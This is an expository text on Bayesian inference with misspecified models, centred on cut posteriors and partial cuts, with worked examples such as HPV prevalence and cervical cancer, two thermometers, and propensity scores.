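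If one wrong model fits clearly better than the others, bagging does not reveal that it is wrong. For the earlier coin with candidates of 50 and 80 percent, after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, bagging gives the 50 percent candidate a probability of about 0.99996 with M = n, and still 0.95 with M = n^0.75. Resampling correctly shows that 50 percent would almost always fit better than 80 percent, but it does not test whether either value is right.

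A reader commenting on a blog post about Oelrich and colleagues' paper, *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), asks what the probability of a model can mean when everyone knows that all the models are wrong. A reasonable answer for a bagged probability is the share of similar datasets in which the model would beat its rivals. For prediction, the blogger prefers methods such as stacking, which chooses the weights that make the models' combined predictions as good as possible. If the coin is fair and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6, weights of 5/9 and 4/9 give a combined probability of exactly one half, whereas the bagged probability of the 0.42 model approaches 1 as the data grow. Stacking cannot do this with models at 0.4 and 0.42, because no weighted average of the two reaches one half.

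The most direct remedy is to add the missing candidate. For evolutionary trees, researchers have proposed giving some prior probability to a tree in which several species split at the same moment, which is like adding the fair coin. Yang and Zhu agree that this resolves the paradox in simulations but object that such trees may be biologically implausible and that the results depend heavily on the prior.

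Analysts can also test each model against the data without comparing it to the others. The 0.6 model predicts 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 15, so 520 heads is five standard deviations too few. The 0.4 model is even further off. Yang and Zhu note that a formal test of this kind should reject all the candidates when they are distinct and equally wrong. They add that biologists have rarely used such tests because there are so many possible trees and the tests require so much computation.

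## Cutting the feedback from a suspect module

Coarsening and bagging apply the same correction to the whole model. Analysts who know which part to distrust can instead estimate the trusted module from its own data alone, then fit the suspect module. Statisticians call this *cutting feedback*.

### The feedback term

As before, the trusted module has parameters φ and data Z, and the suspect module has parameters θ and data Y but also depends on φ. In the air pollution example, φ is the pollution level and θ is its effect on health. The whole model is the product

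$$p(Y,Z,\theta,\varphi) = p(\varphi)\,p(Z\mid\varphi)\;p(\theta)\,p(Y\mid\theta,\varphi).$$

Applying Bayes' rule to all of it gives the *full posterior*:

$$p(\theta,\varphi\mid Y,Z) = p(\varphi\mid Y,Z)\;p(\theta\mid\varphi,Y), \qquad p(\varphi\mid Y,Z)\;\propto\; p(\varphi\mid Z)\;p(Y\mid\varphi).$$

Here p(φ | Z) is the posterior from the trusted module alone. The factor p(Y | φ) is the feedback term,

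$$p(Y\mid\varphi) = \int p(Y\mid\theta,\varphi)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

the probability of the suspect module's data at a given φ, averaged over the prior for θ. It acts as a second likelihood for φ, and if Y is a large dataset and Z a small one, it can outweigh the evidence from the trusted module.

*Feedback in Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2015), a set of lecture slides, shows the effect in a simulated health study. The study measures each person's exposure to some risk only through an imperfect surrogate. A smaller calibration study records both the true exposure and the surrogate, which is enough to estimate their correlation. Plummer simulated health outcomes that jump at a threshold of exposure, then fitted a model in which they rise along a straight line. Including the outcomes lowered the estimated correlation, so the surrogate looked worse than it was. A likely reason is that when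 the surrogate is poor, each person's unknown exposure can shift to wherever the straight line fits best.

### The cut posterior

The *cut posterior* leaves out the feedback term and keeps everything else:

$$p_{\text{cut}}(\theta,\varphi) = p(\varphi\mid Z)\;p(\theta\mid\varphi,Y).$$

To sample from the cut posterior, one draws φ from the trusted module's posterior, then θ from its posterior given Y and that value of φ. Uncertainty about φ carries over to θ because each draw of θ depends on a draw of φ, but Y does not influence φ.

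An older and simpler method is to compute a single best estimate of φ from Z and plug it into the suspect module as if it were exact. This also blocks feedback, but it ignores the uncertainty about φ, so the resulting intervals for θ are usually too narrow. As with the bagged posterior, the variance of θ under the cut posterior is the sum of two terms, the average variance with φ held fixed and the variance of the mean of θ as φ varies. Plugging in an estimate leaves out the second term.

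Much of the early work on cuts came from drug research, where φ describes the concentration of a drug in the blood and θ the body's response to it. Yu, Nott and Smith (2021), in *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models*, trace these cuts to earlier two-stage methods. Non-Bayesian statisticians had found that estimating the concentrations first and then plugging them into the response model was fast, efficient and robust to errors in that model. Cuts are a Bayesian version of this approach that carries the uncertainty about φ into the estimate of θ.

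Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009), in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*, treated the problem more generally, using the term *modularization* for analyses in which the parts of a model interact more weakly than Bayes' rule prescribes. Their main examples are computer simulations of real processes, where one suspect source of information can have too much influence on the others. Modularization changes the rules of inference, whereas the usual advice is to improve the flawed model. Yu and colleagues summarize the case for it by saying that it can give more sensible estimates from the existing model and helps parameters keep their intended meaning. For example, if φ is meant to be a drug concentration, its estimate should not be whatever value makes the response curve fit.

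### Virus prevalence and cervical cancer

The standard example of a cut, from *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models* (Plummer, 2015), simplifies a study of cervical cancer. About 20 high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV) cause this cancer. The study examined how strongly their prevalence is related to the incidence of the disease across 13 countries, and the example uses the data for women aged 55 to 64.

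In country i, a survey tested Nᵢ women and found Zᵢ of them infected. A cancer registry recorded Yᵢ cases over Tᵢ woman-years, where one woman-year is one woman observed for one year. The model is

$$Z_i \sim \text{Binomial}(N_i,\varphi_i), \qquad Y_i \sim \text{Poisson}\big(T_i\,e^{\theta_1+\theta_2\varphi_i}\big).$$

The trusted module, on the left, assumes only that the number of infected women in a survey depends on the true prevalence φᵢ. The suspect module, on the right, assumes that the logarithm of the cancer rate rises linearly with prevalence, along the same line in all 13 countries. Plummer calls this dose-response relationship speculative. The model leaves out smoking, childbirth and hormonal contraceptives, which also affect the risk.

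The quantity of interest is the slope θ₂. A country with a prevalence 10 percentage points higher has about 2.7 times the cancer rate if θ₂ is 10, and about 7.4 times the rate if θ₂ is 20.

The full and cut posteriors for the slope hardly overlap, and the full posterior gives much steeper slopes. The two analyses use the same data and formulas, and differ only in whether the cancer data can change the estimates of prevalence. In the full model, the cancer data shift these estimates away from the survey results, which brings the countries closer to a single line. Jacob and colleagues repeated the analysis and found that the full posterior for prevalence agreed with the surveys in some countries but not in others.

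They also tested whether the cancer data, interpreted through the suspect module, helped to predict the survey results, and found that the data made the predictions worse. The trusted module's prior treats every prevalence from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and predictions from this prior alone had a log score of −64.8. Predictions that also used the cancer data scored −74.9, so they gave the actual survey results about 24,000 times less probability. This is good evidence that the suspect module is wrong in a way that distorts φ.

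The ranking was different for predicting the cancer data. The full posterior scored 109 points higher than the cut posterior, because it could adjust the prevalences to fit the cancer cases. The cut posterior scored 340 points higher than plugging in a single estimate of each prevalence. Plugging in does so badly here because it ignores uncertainty about the prevalences, which accounts for about 98 percent of the variance of the slope in Plummer's analysis. Without that uncertainty, the slope's standard deviation would be only about a seventh as large.

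### Why the OpenBUGS cut function fails

Many analysts computed cuts with the built-in "cut" function in OpenBUGS, a program for Bayesian analysis. The OpenBUGS manual compares the function to a valve that lets prior information flow down from φ to θ but stops likelihood information from flowing up. Plummer showed that the function generally does not sample from the cut posterior.

OpenBUGS uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which updates φ and θ in turn, many thousands of times. The cut function changes only the update of φ, by leaving out the likelihood of Y. This works if the program can draw θ directly from p(θ | φ, Y). In most models it can't, so it moves θ from its current value by a rule that would eventually produce the right distribution if φ stayed fixed. But φ does not stay fixed:

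1. The chain starts an iteration with a value of θ that suits the old φ.
2. The program draws a new φ from p(φ | Z), without regard to the current θ.
3. It moves θ part of the way towards values that suit the new φ.
4. It draws another φ before θ has caught up.

The values of θ therefore lag behind φ, and the size of the resulting error depends on the rule that moves θ.

A small example shows how this changes the answer. Suppose φ is equally likely to be A or B given Z, and θ can be low or high. Given Y, the probability of a high θ is 0.1 if φ is A and 0.6 if φ is B. Under the cut posterior, the probability of a high θ is the average, 0.35, and drawing θ directly gives this result. Now suppose the program instead uses a common MCMC rule that proposes switching θ to its other value half the time. It always accepts the switch if the other value is more probable, and otherwise accepts with a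 probability equal to the other value's probability divided by the current value's. If φ stayed at A, θ would be high 10 percent of the time, and if φ stayed at B, 60 percent. But if φ changes at random before every step, θ switches from low to high with an average probability of 0.278 and from high to low with an average of 0.417. It is then high 0.278/(0.278 + 0.417) = 40 percent of the time, instead of 35.

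In the cervical cancer example, Plummer ran the cut function with three of OpenBUGS's update methods and got three different distributions for the slope. In an ordinary analysis, all three methods would converge to the same posterior and differ only in speed. Running two chains with each method, a common convergence check, did not reveal the problem because each pair of chains agreed. OpenBUGS does not default to the method that came closest to the right answer, and identifying that method required a separate calculation.

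The cause is the missing p(Y | φ). In ordinary MCMC, the update of φ takes into account how well each value fits Y together with the current θ, which keeps the two in balance. The cut removes this link. To restore the balance, the program could accept or reject each move of θ with a probability based on the ratio

$$\frac{p(\theta_{\text{new}}\mid Y,\varphi_{\text{new}})}{p(\theta_{\text{old}}\mid Y,\varphi_{\text{old}})} = \frac{p(Y,\theta_{\text{new}}\mid\varphi_{\text{new}})}{p(Y,\theta_{\text{old}}\mid\varphi_{\text{old}})}\cdot\frac{p(Y\mid\varphi_{\text{old}})}{p(Y\mid\varphi_{\text{new}})}.$$

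The first fraction on the right is usually easy to compute. The second contains the feedback term, p(Y | φ), at two values of φ. When φ is the same in both places, as in an ordinary update of θ, this fraction equals 1. In a cut, φ has changed, so the program would need to calculate p(Y | φ), an integral over all possible values of θ that has a formula only in very simple models. The definition of the cut posterior leads to the same difficulty, because removing the feedback makes it proportional to the whole model divided by p(Y | φ).

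### Multiple imputation and tempered steps

*Multiple imputation* avoids the problem. The analyst draws many values of φ from p(φ | Z), runs a separate analysis of Y for each, and pools the results. Because φ stays fixed within each analysis, the sampler for θ has time to converge. If the distribution of θ is roughly normal, a standard formula can combine a small number of analyses. In the cancer example, 20 analyses gave about the right centre and width for the slope but were less accurate in the tails. Plummer used 1,000 to get the full shape of the distribution.

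He also proposed a way to get an approximate answer from a single chain. The program moves from the old φ to the new one in m equal steps, updates θ at each step and keeps only the last value. The small steps make it easier for θ to adjust to the new φ, and the repeated updates weaken its dependence on the old one. Repetition helps even without the small steps. In the small example above, updating θ four times for every draw of φ lowers the share of high values from 40 percent to 35.5 percent.

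In the cancer example, Plummer repeatedly doubled the number of steps, m, from 1 to 128, and the results appeared to settle between 64 and 128. He describes the justification as heuristic, and the analyst has to check separately that m is large enough.

### Optimization instead of sampling

Running a separate chain for every draw of φ is slow for large models. Yu and colleagues instead use variational approximation, as in variational bagging. For each φ, they look within a convenient family for the distribution q(θ | φ) closest to p(θ | φ, Y). The average divergence to minimize is

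$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\varphi\mid Z)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta\mid\varphi)}\big[\log q(\theta\mid\varphi) - \log p(Y\mid\theta,\varphi) - \log p(\theta)\big] + \log p(Y\mid\varphi)\Big].$$

The feedback term appears again, but it does not depend on q, so the q that minimizes the rest of the expression also minimizes the whole, and there is no need to calculate p(Y | φ). Yu and colleagues report that their method is about ten times as fast as existing MCMC approaches.

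The approximation can only be as good as the chosen family. If q is always a normal distribution, for example, it cannot reproduce a posterior with two peaks. A normalizing flow makes the family more flexible by using a neural network to transform a simple distribution, such as a normal one, into a more complicated one. If the network also takes φ as an input, it can represent a different distribution of θ for every value of φ. The analyst trains it once, on many draws of φ, and can then produce a matching θ for any φ almost instantly. A flow can still fit badly where it had few training draws, so it is sensible to compare its results with multiple imputation at a few values of φ.

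*Posterior bootstrap* methods also avoid Markov chains. They give the observations random weights, find the φ that best fits the reweighted Z, then find the θ that best fits the reweighted Y given that φ, and repeat this many times. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) develops such a method for cut posteriors. The repetitions are independent, so they can run in parallel.

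Working in two stages also helps when data are confidential. Jacob and colleagues point out that the team analyzing Y needs only a set of draws from p(φ | Z), not Z itself. The team can then recover the full posterior by weighting each draw of φ in proportion to an estimate of p(Y | φ). This works only if the feedback is mild. If it is strong, few or none of the draws lie where the full posterior is concentrated.

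### Is a cut posterior a posterior?

A cut posterior is a valid probability distribution, but no prior and likelihood in the model produce it through Bayes' rule. Plummer writes that it therefore cannot represent any individual's coherent belief. Someone who believed the whole model would let Y change their view of φ, and if they thought Y carried no information about φ, they would have no reason to use φ when explaining Y. In his slides, he describes cuts as a refusal to learn about certain parameters.

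His own partial answer is that the cut posterior may represent the consensus of two people who see different data and share only summaries. One studies Z and reports a distribution for φ. The other uses that report to analyze Y and sends nothing back. Much of science works this way, for example when researchers take a prior from a published study without revising that study's conclusions.

The objection is also weaker when the analyst suspects one module, because coherence is a reason to adopt the full posterior only if the model expresses the analyst's beliefs. It would be ideal to write a better model, but this requires knowing what is wrong with the suspect module.

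In his slides, Plummer also suggests a way to weaken feedback while still using Bayes' rule in the second stage. In his simulated study, thousands of outcomes influence the few parameters that describe the surrogate's quality. He proposes giving each person a separate copy of these parameters, estimated from all the calibration data but only that person's outcome. With m calibration measurements and N outcomes, the influence of the outcomes would then be of order 1/m instead of N/m. For 100 measurements and 10,000 outcomes, that is 0.01 instead of 100. Plummer presents this as a hypothesis to test. The method also requires much more computation.

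Liu and Goudie (2022), in *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*, defend the cut posterior in another way. They prove that it is the closest distribution to the full model, in KL divergence, among those that block the feedback. For two modules, the proof is short. Consider any distribution of the form p(φ | Z) q(θ | φ), in which φ follows the trusted module's own posterior. Its divergence from the full posterior splits into two parts:

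$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\varphi\mid Z)\,\big\|\,p(\varphi\mid Y,Z)\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\varphi\mid Z)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta\mid\varphi)\,\big\|\,p(\theta\mid\varphi,Y)\big)\Big].$$

The first part does not depend on q. The second part is zero when q(θ | φ) equals p(θ | φ, Y), which gives the cut posterior, and positive otherwise. The first part therefore measures how far q must depart from the full posterior to block the feedback. For example, if Y would shift a normal posterior for φ by two standard deviations without changing its width, the divergence is 2.

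Yu and colleagues had already proved the result for two modules, and Liu and Goudie extend it to models with any number of variables. Both versions fix the trusted module's posterior p(φ | Z) from the start. The theorem shows that, once the analyst has decided to estimate φ from Z alone, the cut posterior makes no further changes to the model. Closeness to a distrusted model is not valuable in itself, however, and the theorem does not show that p(φ | Z) is the right distribution for φ. Leaving φ at its prior would also block the feedback, and the analyst's only reason not to do so is trust in the first module.

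### What the cut guarantees

Under the cut posterior, the distribution of φ is exactly p(φ | Z) at any sample size, regardless of the suspect module's assumptions or the value of Y. But the cut protects φ only from errors in the suspect module. If the trusted module is correct, p(φ | Z) concentrates on the true value as Z grows, under the usual conditions. If the trusted module is wrong, p(φ | Z) concentrates on that module's pseudo-true value, possibly with the wrong width, and the cut discards any evidence in Y that might have corrected the error.

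*Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) proves that when the trusted module is right and the suspect module is clearly wrong, the cut posterior concentrates on the true φ and the full posterior does not. If the suspect module is only slightly wrong, the two posteriors may have nearly the same centre. The full posterior is then narrower because it uses more data, and it is unclear which is better. A partial cut, which lets some of the feedback through, is a possible compromise.

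Jacob and colleagues tested the guarantee in a simulation. They generated 1,000 people with six characteristics each that affected both whether they received a treatment and whether they had a certain outcome. The treatment had no effect. To correct for differences between treated and untreated people, analysts often estimate each person's *propensity score*, the probability of receiving the treatment given their characteristics, and compare people with similar scores. The module for the scores was correct, but the module for the outcome was wrong because it adjusted for the characteristics only by sorting people into five groups by score.

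The full posterior used the outcomes to help estimate the scores. This distorted some of the estimates in the first module and shifted the estimated treatment effect below zero. The cut posterior was centred near zero, as was the result of plugging in a single estimate of the scores. Another reason to cut here, which does not depend on the simulation, is that propensity scores are an attempt to imitate a randomized trial, where researchers assign treatments before anyone knows the outcomes.

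The cut does not protect θ, because a wrong module generally gives a wrong θ even when φ is correct. The estimated effect only happened to come out right in this simulation. A cut can also bias θ when both modules are right. Plummer's slides list inconsistent inference among the statistical problems of cuts, and a calculation shows one way it can arise. Suppose φ contains the true exposure of each person in a study, these exposures have variance 1, and the measurements Z leave half of this variance unexplained. Suppose also that the outcome rises by 1 unit for each unit of exposure. Half the variance of exposures drawn from p(φ | Z) then comes from the best estimate and half from random noise, and only the best estimate is related to the outcomes. Regressing the outcomes on these draws gives a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, however many people take part.

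The full posterior avoids this bias if both modules are right, because it uses the outcomes to help estimate each person's exposure. Plugging in the best estimates also gives a slope of 1 in this case, but understates the uncertainty. More precise measurements reduce the cut posterior's bias, but adding more people measured with the same precision does not. In the cancer example, the survey errors flatten the slope in a similar way, so part of the gap between the two posteriors may come from the cut itself and not from the faulty dose-response curve. The cut posterior is the safer source for the prevalences, but its slope may still be wrong.

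The guarantee also depends on choosing the right module to trust. Liu and Goudie discuss a health study in which most participants have only a surrogate measurement of exposure, while a small, carefully run validation study also records the true exposure. Both studies contain information about the quality of the surrogate, so a cut is mathematically possible in either direction. An analyst who trusts the validation study can use the cut to keep the main study from influencing its estimates, but cutting the other way leaves the validation data out of the result entirely.

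Even a well-chosen cut does not fix the suspect module. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* proposes using the cut to improve it. The analyst replaces the suspect module's log-likelihood with another measure of fit, such as one that gives less weight to outliers, and compares the cut and full posteriors again. If they now agree, the original likelihood probably caused the conflict, and the analyst may no longer need the cut.

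## Choosing between a full cut, a partial cut and none

A cut prevents errors in the suspect module from affecting the estimate of φ, but it also discards any sound information that Y contains about φ. Suppose two thermometers measure the same constant temperature, φ. An accurate one takes 100 readings (Z) and a cheap one takes 900 (Y), each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The suspect module assumes that the cheap thermometer is right on average and has no parameters of its own. With a flat prior, the cut posterior is centred on the average of the 100 accurate readings, which is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The full posterior is centred on the average of all 1,000 readings. If the cheap thermometer reads b degrees too high on average, this overall average has a bias of 0.9b degrees but a standard deviation of about 0.03 degrees.

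The expected squared error is 0.01 for the cut posterior's centre and 0.81b² + 0.001 for the full posterior's. The full posterior is therefore more accurate only if the suspect module's bias, b, is below about 0.105 degrees, which is too small to detect reliably from the data. This threshold equals the standard error of the difference between the two thermometers' averages, so a standard 5 percent test would detect a bias of that size in only about one dataset in six.

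### Scoring the candidates by prediction

Jacob and colleagues were the source of the earlier comparisons of predictive scores, and they turn such scores into a decision rule. To score a distribution for φ, the analyst uses it to predict the first trusted observation, updates it on that observation, predicts the next, and adds up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. Starting from the prior gives log p(Z), the score of the trusted module alone. Starting from what Y implies about φ gives log p(Z | Y), the score of the full model. The rule has two steps:

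1. Choose the distribution for φ that predicts Z best.
2. Among the joint distributions for φ and θ that include this distribution for φ, choose the one that predicts Y best.

The first step does not use Y because the trusted module defines φ. Using the same symbol in both modules assumes that it means the same thing in each, which can be false when the suspect module is wrong. Jacob and colleagues add that someone who only wants predictions can ignore the order of the steps and choose whichever option scores highest.

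The rule was applied to the simulated example in which the treatment has no effect. There, the trusted module estimates each person's probability of receiving the treatment, and the suspect module describes the outcomes.

| Distribution | Score for predicting treatments | Score for predicting outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut posterior | −632.9 | −648.7 |
| Full posterior | −664.4 | −646.2 |
| Posterior from the outcomes alone | −6,775.7 | −624.0 |

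Letting the outcomes influence φ made the actual treatments about 5 × 10¹³ times less probable, so the first step selects the distribution for φ based on the trusted module alone. Of the candidate joint distributions, only the cut posterior includes that distribution. The rule therefore selects the cut, although both alternatives predict the outcomes better. This choice is right here because the cut posterior put the treatment effect near zero.

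The rule is less reliable for slight errors because log p(Z) depends on the prior for φ. Suppose the prior for the temperature is normal, centred near the accurate readings, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The first accurate reading is then hard to predict without the cheap thermometer. Y narrows the range, which favours the full posterior, so the rule keeps it unless the two averages differ by more than about 0.32 degrees. With a bias of 0.2 degrees, the rule would usually keep the full posterior, even though its typical error is 0.18 degrees, compared with 0.10 for the cut.

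### Letting part of the feedback through

Carmona and Nicholls proposed *semi-modular inference* in 2020 as an alternative to choosing between all of the feedback and none. An influence parameter γ between 0 and 1 sets how much Y counts when the analyst learns φ. The method has two stages, which *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* also extends to other measures of fit. The first stage uses a temporary copy of θ, written θ̃, and raises the suspect module's likelihood to the power γ:

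$$p_\gamma(\varphi,\tilde\theta\mid Y,Z)\;\propto\;p(\varphi)\,p(Z\mid\varphi)\;p(\tilde\theta)\,p(Y\mid\tilde\theta,\varphi)^{\gamma}.$$

The second stage discards the copy and fits θ itself to Y at full strength:

$$p_{\text{semi}}(\varphi,\theta)=\left[\int p_\gamma(\varphi,\tilde\theta\mid Y,Z)\,d\tilde\theta\right]p(\theta\mid\varphi,Y).$$

This is the full posterior when γ = 1 and the cut posterior when γ = 0. The second stage is necessary because Y has too little influence on θ̃ when γ is small. At γ = 0, θ̃ would follow its prior, whereas the cut posterior uses all of Y to estimate θ.

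In the thermometer example, each cheap reading counts as a fraction γ of a full reading. The table gives the root mean squared error of the posterior mean, in degrees, and the value of γ that minimizes it.

| Bias of the cheap thermometer | Cut | Full | Best γ | Error at best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.31 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.073 |
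| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.183 | 0.027 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.901 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

A partial cut helps most when the cut and full posteriors are about equally good, and barely helps when the bias is large. The best γ depends on the bias, which analysts don't know; if they did, they would subtract it rather than use a partial cut. They therefore choose γ by how well the resulting posterior predicts data, or by how strongly the two modules conflict.

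*Cutting feedback and modularized analyses* also proposes a version that has no temporary copy and raises the feedback term itself to the power γ, so that φ has a density proportional to p(φ | Z) p(Y | φ)^γ. This requires p(Y | φ), the integral that makes cuts hard to compute, but the paper approximates it with a large-sample formula. The two versions gave similar results on the cervical cancer data.

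### When a mixture beats the cut

The most detailed theory of partial cuts concerns a simpler construction. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* leaves the likelihood alone and averages the two posteriors for φ,

$$p_\omega(\varphi)=(1-\omega)\,p(\varphi\mid Z)+\omega\,p(\varphi\mid Y,Z),$$

then draws θ given φ and Y as before. For a single quantity of interest, with mean m and variance v under each posterior, the proposed weight is

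$$\omega=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{v_{\text{cut}}-v_{\text{full}}}{(m_{\text{cut}}-m_{\text{full}})^2}\right\},$$

or zero if the full posterior is no narrower than the cut. The numerator is the variance that the feedback removes, and the denominator indicates how much bias it may add. For the thermometers, ω is 1 if the two averages differ by 0.1 degrees, 0.28 if they differ by 0.2, and 0.01 if they differ by a whole degree.

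The theory covers a suspect module that is slightly wrong. It assumes that the real density of the data is the model's density multiplied by 1 + δ(z)/√n, for some fixed function δ. This error shrinks like 1/√n, as does the width of the posterior, so bias and width remain comparable at every sample size, and no test can reliably decide which posterior is more accurate. Real errors do not shrink as data arrive, but assuming that they do makes it possible to study errors near the limit of detection mathematically. For the two thermometers, such an error is a bias of about 0.1 degrees, which would fall to about 0.01 with 100 times as many readings. The theory also assumes that the error does not bias the estimate of φ from the trusted module.

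The theorem compares the methods by their risk, which is the expected loss of a draw from the posterior, averaged over repeated datasets. The loss can be squared error or another smooth measure. The mixture's risk is never higher than the cut posterior's, whatever the size of the slight error, if two conditions hold. First, the total amount by which the full posterior reduces variance relative to the cut posterior, summed over directions of the parameter space, must be more than twice the largest reduction in any single direction. Second, the numerator of ω must not be too large.

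This condition requires at least three parameters. It resembles James and Stein's classic result that, when estimating three or more means at once, pulling the sample averages towards a fixed point reduces the total expected squared error. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem doesn't cover the formula above for a single quantity, so the evidence for that formula comes from simulations.

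The mixture also has a lower risk than the full posterior if the full posterior's extra squared bias is at least as large as its reduction in variance. If the suspect module is clearly wrong, the means of the cut and full posteriors stay apart while their variances shrink, so the weight ω goes to zero and the mixture approaches the cut posterior.

One of the paper's simulations has 100 groups, one of which may have an unusual average. The task is to estimate that group's noise level, whose true value is 0.5. The other groups' averages have mean zero and standard deviation 1. The table shows the squared-error risk, multiplied by 100, from 500 datasets per row.

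| Observations per group | True average of the unusual group | Cut | Full | Mixture | Average ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10.5 | 8,679 | 10.5 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.58 | 4.69 | 2.97 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.47 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The mixture matches the cut posterior when the outlier is extreme and beats both the full and cut posteriors in every other row, but its intervals no longer have known coverage. Under slight misspecification, only the cut posterior's intervals for φ contain the true value at the stated rate, so an analyst who needs a trustworthy interval should still use the cut posterior.

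The right weight also depends on which parameter is of interest. The paper's last example tests the hypothesis that growing cities in early Mesopotamia fed themselves by farming more land less intensively. The data are measurements of nitrogen in ancient grain, and a suspect module fills in the unknown manure levels from the size of each site. For the coefficient that tests the hypothesis, the formula gave ω = 0, a full cut, and the evidence for the hypothesis was weaker than under the full posterior. For five other parameters of the same module, the weights ranged from 0.2 to 1. It is not known whether the theorem's guarantees extend to the tempered version of Carmona and Nicholls.

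### More than two modules

Larger models require a general definition of a module. Liu and Goudie represent the model as a directed graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B if the distribution of B depends directly on A. The analyst divides the observed variables into groups and builds a module around each group by following the arrows backwards and adding every variable along the way. Each path ends when there are no more arrows to follow or when it reaches an observed variable outside the group, which is also added. The resulting module is self-contained, meaning that it has everything needed for its own Bayesian analysis.

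In the health study with a surrogate for exposure, the main study's module contains the effect of exposure on health, each participant's true exposure, and two sets of parameters, one describing who tends to be exposed and the other describing how the surrogate relates to true exposure. The validation study's module contains only these two sets. Modules can therefore overlap, and the analyst chooses which data may inform the parameters they share.

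The analyst puts the modules in order so that earlier ones can inform later ones but not the reverse. If modules A, B and C form a chain, the analyst estimates A's parameters from A's data, then B's given A's, then C's given both. Liu and Goudie handle larger models by repeatedly splitting a module in two. Their definition of a module may not be final, since *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses* describes the question as unsettled.

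Each of d suspect modules can be cut or left uncut, which gives 2^d combinations, or more than 30,000 for 15 modules. Kock, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals*, replace the search over these combinations with a continuous one by giving each suspect module its own influence parameter. A *copula* models how variables move together, separately from each variable's own distribution, called its marginal. Fitting a copula requires each observation's percentile within its marginal, so a wrong marginal distorts the estimated dependence.

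An analyst can also get percentiles by ranking the data, without modelling the marginal. For each variable j, Kock and colleagues average the model's percentile, with weight γⱼ, and the rank percentile, with weight 1 − γⱼ. If an observation is at the 90th percentile under the model and the 80th by rank, γⱼ = 0.5 puts it at the 85th. Setting γⱼ to zero cuts off that marginal's influence on the copula, but the data on variable j still inform the marginal. An automatic search tries different combinations of the γⱼ and keeps the one that scores best on a criterion the analyst chooses.

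One application of the method used daily US data from January 2022 to June 2025 on stock market volatility and the yields of bonds rated AAA and BBB. The search gave γ = 1.00 for volatility, 0.61 for AAA yields and 0.00 for BBB yields. These values match the fit of the marginals, which was good for volatility, worse for AAA yields and worst for BBB yields. The standard posterior made the dependence between volatility and yields almost perfectly symmetric, while the cut and partially cut posteriors showed clear asymmetry, as in the raw data. The criterion for choosing γ measured how well the marginals fitted the data already used for estimation, but the main aim was to estimate dependence.

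Knowing which module is wrong is not enough to decide how much to cut, as Kock and colleagues show in a simulation of two variables with a correct copula, one correct marginal and one wrong one. Cutting only the wrong marginal improved the estimates of the dependence and of that marginal, but made the estimates of the correct marginal worse. The standard posterior had underestimated the dependence, which limited how much error spread from the wrong marginal to the correct one. When the dependence was estimated better, more of the error spread. On a criterion that scored the whole model, partial cuts of both marginals did better than the standard posterior or any combination of full cuts.

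### Changing the measure of fit or the penalty

All of these methods reduce the suspect module's influence but keep its likelihood. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses* proposes replacing that likelihood when the cut and full posteriors conflict, and reports two tests of this. One test simulated 100 groups, including one outlier, and replaced the normal log-likelihood for the group averages with Tukey's loss, which stops growing once a deviation is large enough. The cut and full posteriors for the outlying group's noise level then agreed, which suggests that the original conflict came from the normal distribution's thin tails.

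On the cervical cancer data, the replacement allowed the number of cases to vary much more than the Poisson model permits. The cut and full posteriors disagreed even with a variance 150 times the mean. Extra random variation in the case counts is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem, and an analyst should check other assumptions, such as that of one straight line for all 13 countries.

A cut also leaves the trusted module exposed to its own prior. Tan, Nott and Frazier (2025), in *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models*, address this by changing the penalty for moving away from the prior. Each stage of their cut is an optimization problem that balances misfit to the data against this penalty, and they replace the usual KL divergence with the Rényi divergence,

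$$D_\alpha(q\,\|\,p)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\int q(\theta)^{\alpha}\,p(\theta)^{1-\alpha}\,d\theta.$$

This divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. The misfit term is also rescaled for each α, because the divergence shrinks as α decreases.

The test used 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 20 reliable observations and 1,000 biased ones. The true mean was 5, but its prior was centred at 10 with a standard deviation of 1.

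| Method | Average error of the estimated mean | 95% interval contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.45 | 43% |
| Ordinary cut | 0.24 | 81% |
| Cut with α = 0.5 | 0.21 | 99.5% |
| Cut with α = 0.05 | 0.07 | 100% |

With a vague prior, the ordinary cut had almost no bias and its intervals covered the true mean 94 percent of the time, so the bad prior caused the cut's poor results in the table. A small α removes most of the bias but makes the intervals wider than they need to be. Tan and colleagues give no rule for choosing α from the data in this example.

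### Knowing which module to distrust

All of these methods require the analyst to choose which module to trust, and most give no warning if that choice is wrong. Jacob and colleagues' rule scores every distribution for φ by how well it predicts Z, and the theorem about mixtures assumes that the estimate from Z alone is unbiased. If the thermometer assumed to be accurate actually reads a degree too high, the formula for ω still gives 99 percent of the weight to the posterior based on its readings.

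The readings show that the thermometers disagree but not which one is wrong. Finding out requires outside knowledge, such as how the instruments were made, or more data, such as readings from both in melting ice, which is known to be at 0 degrees.

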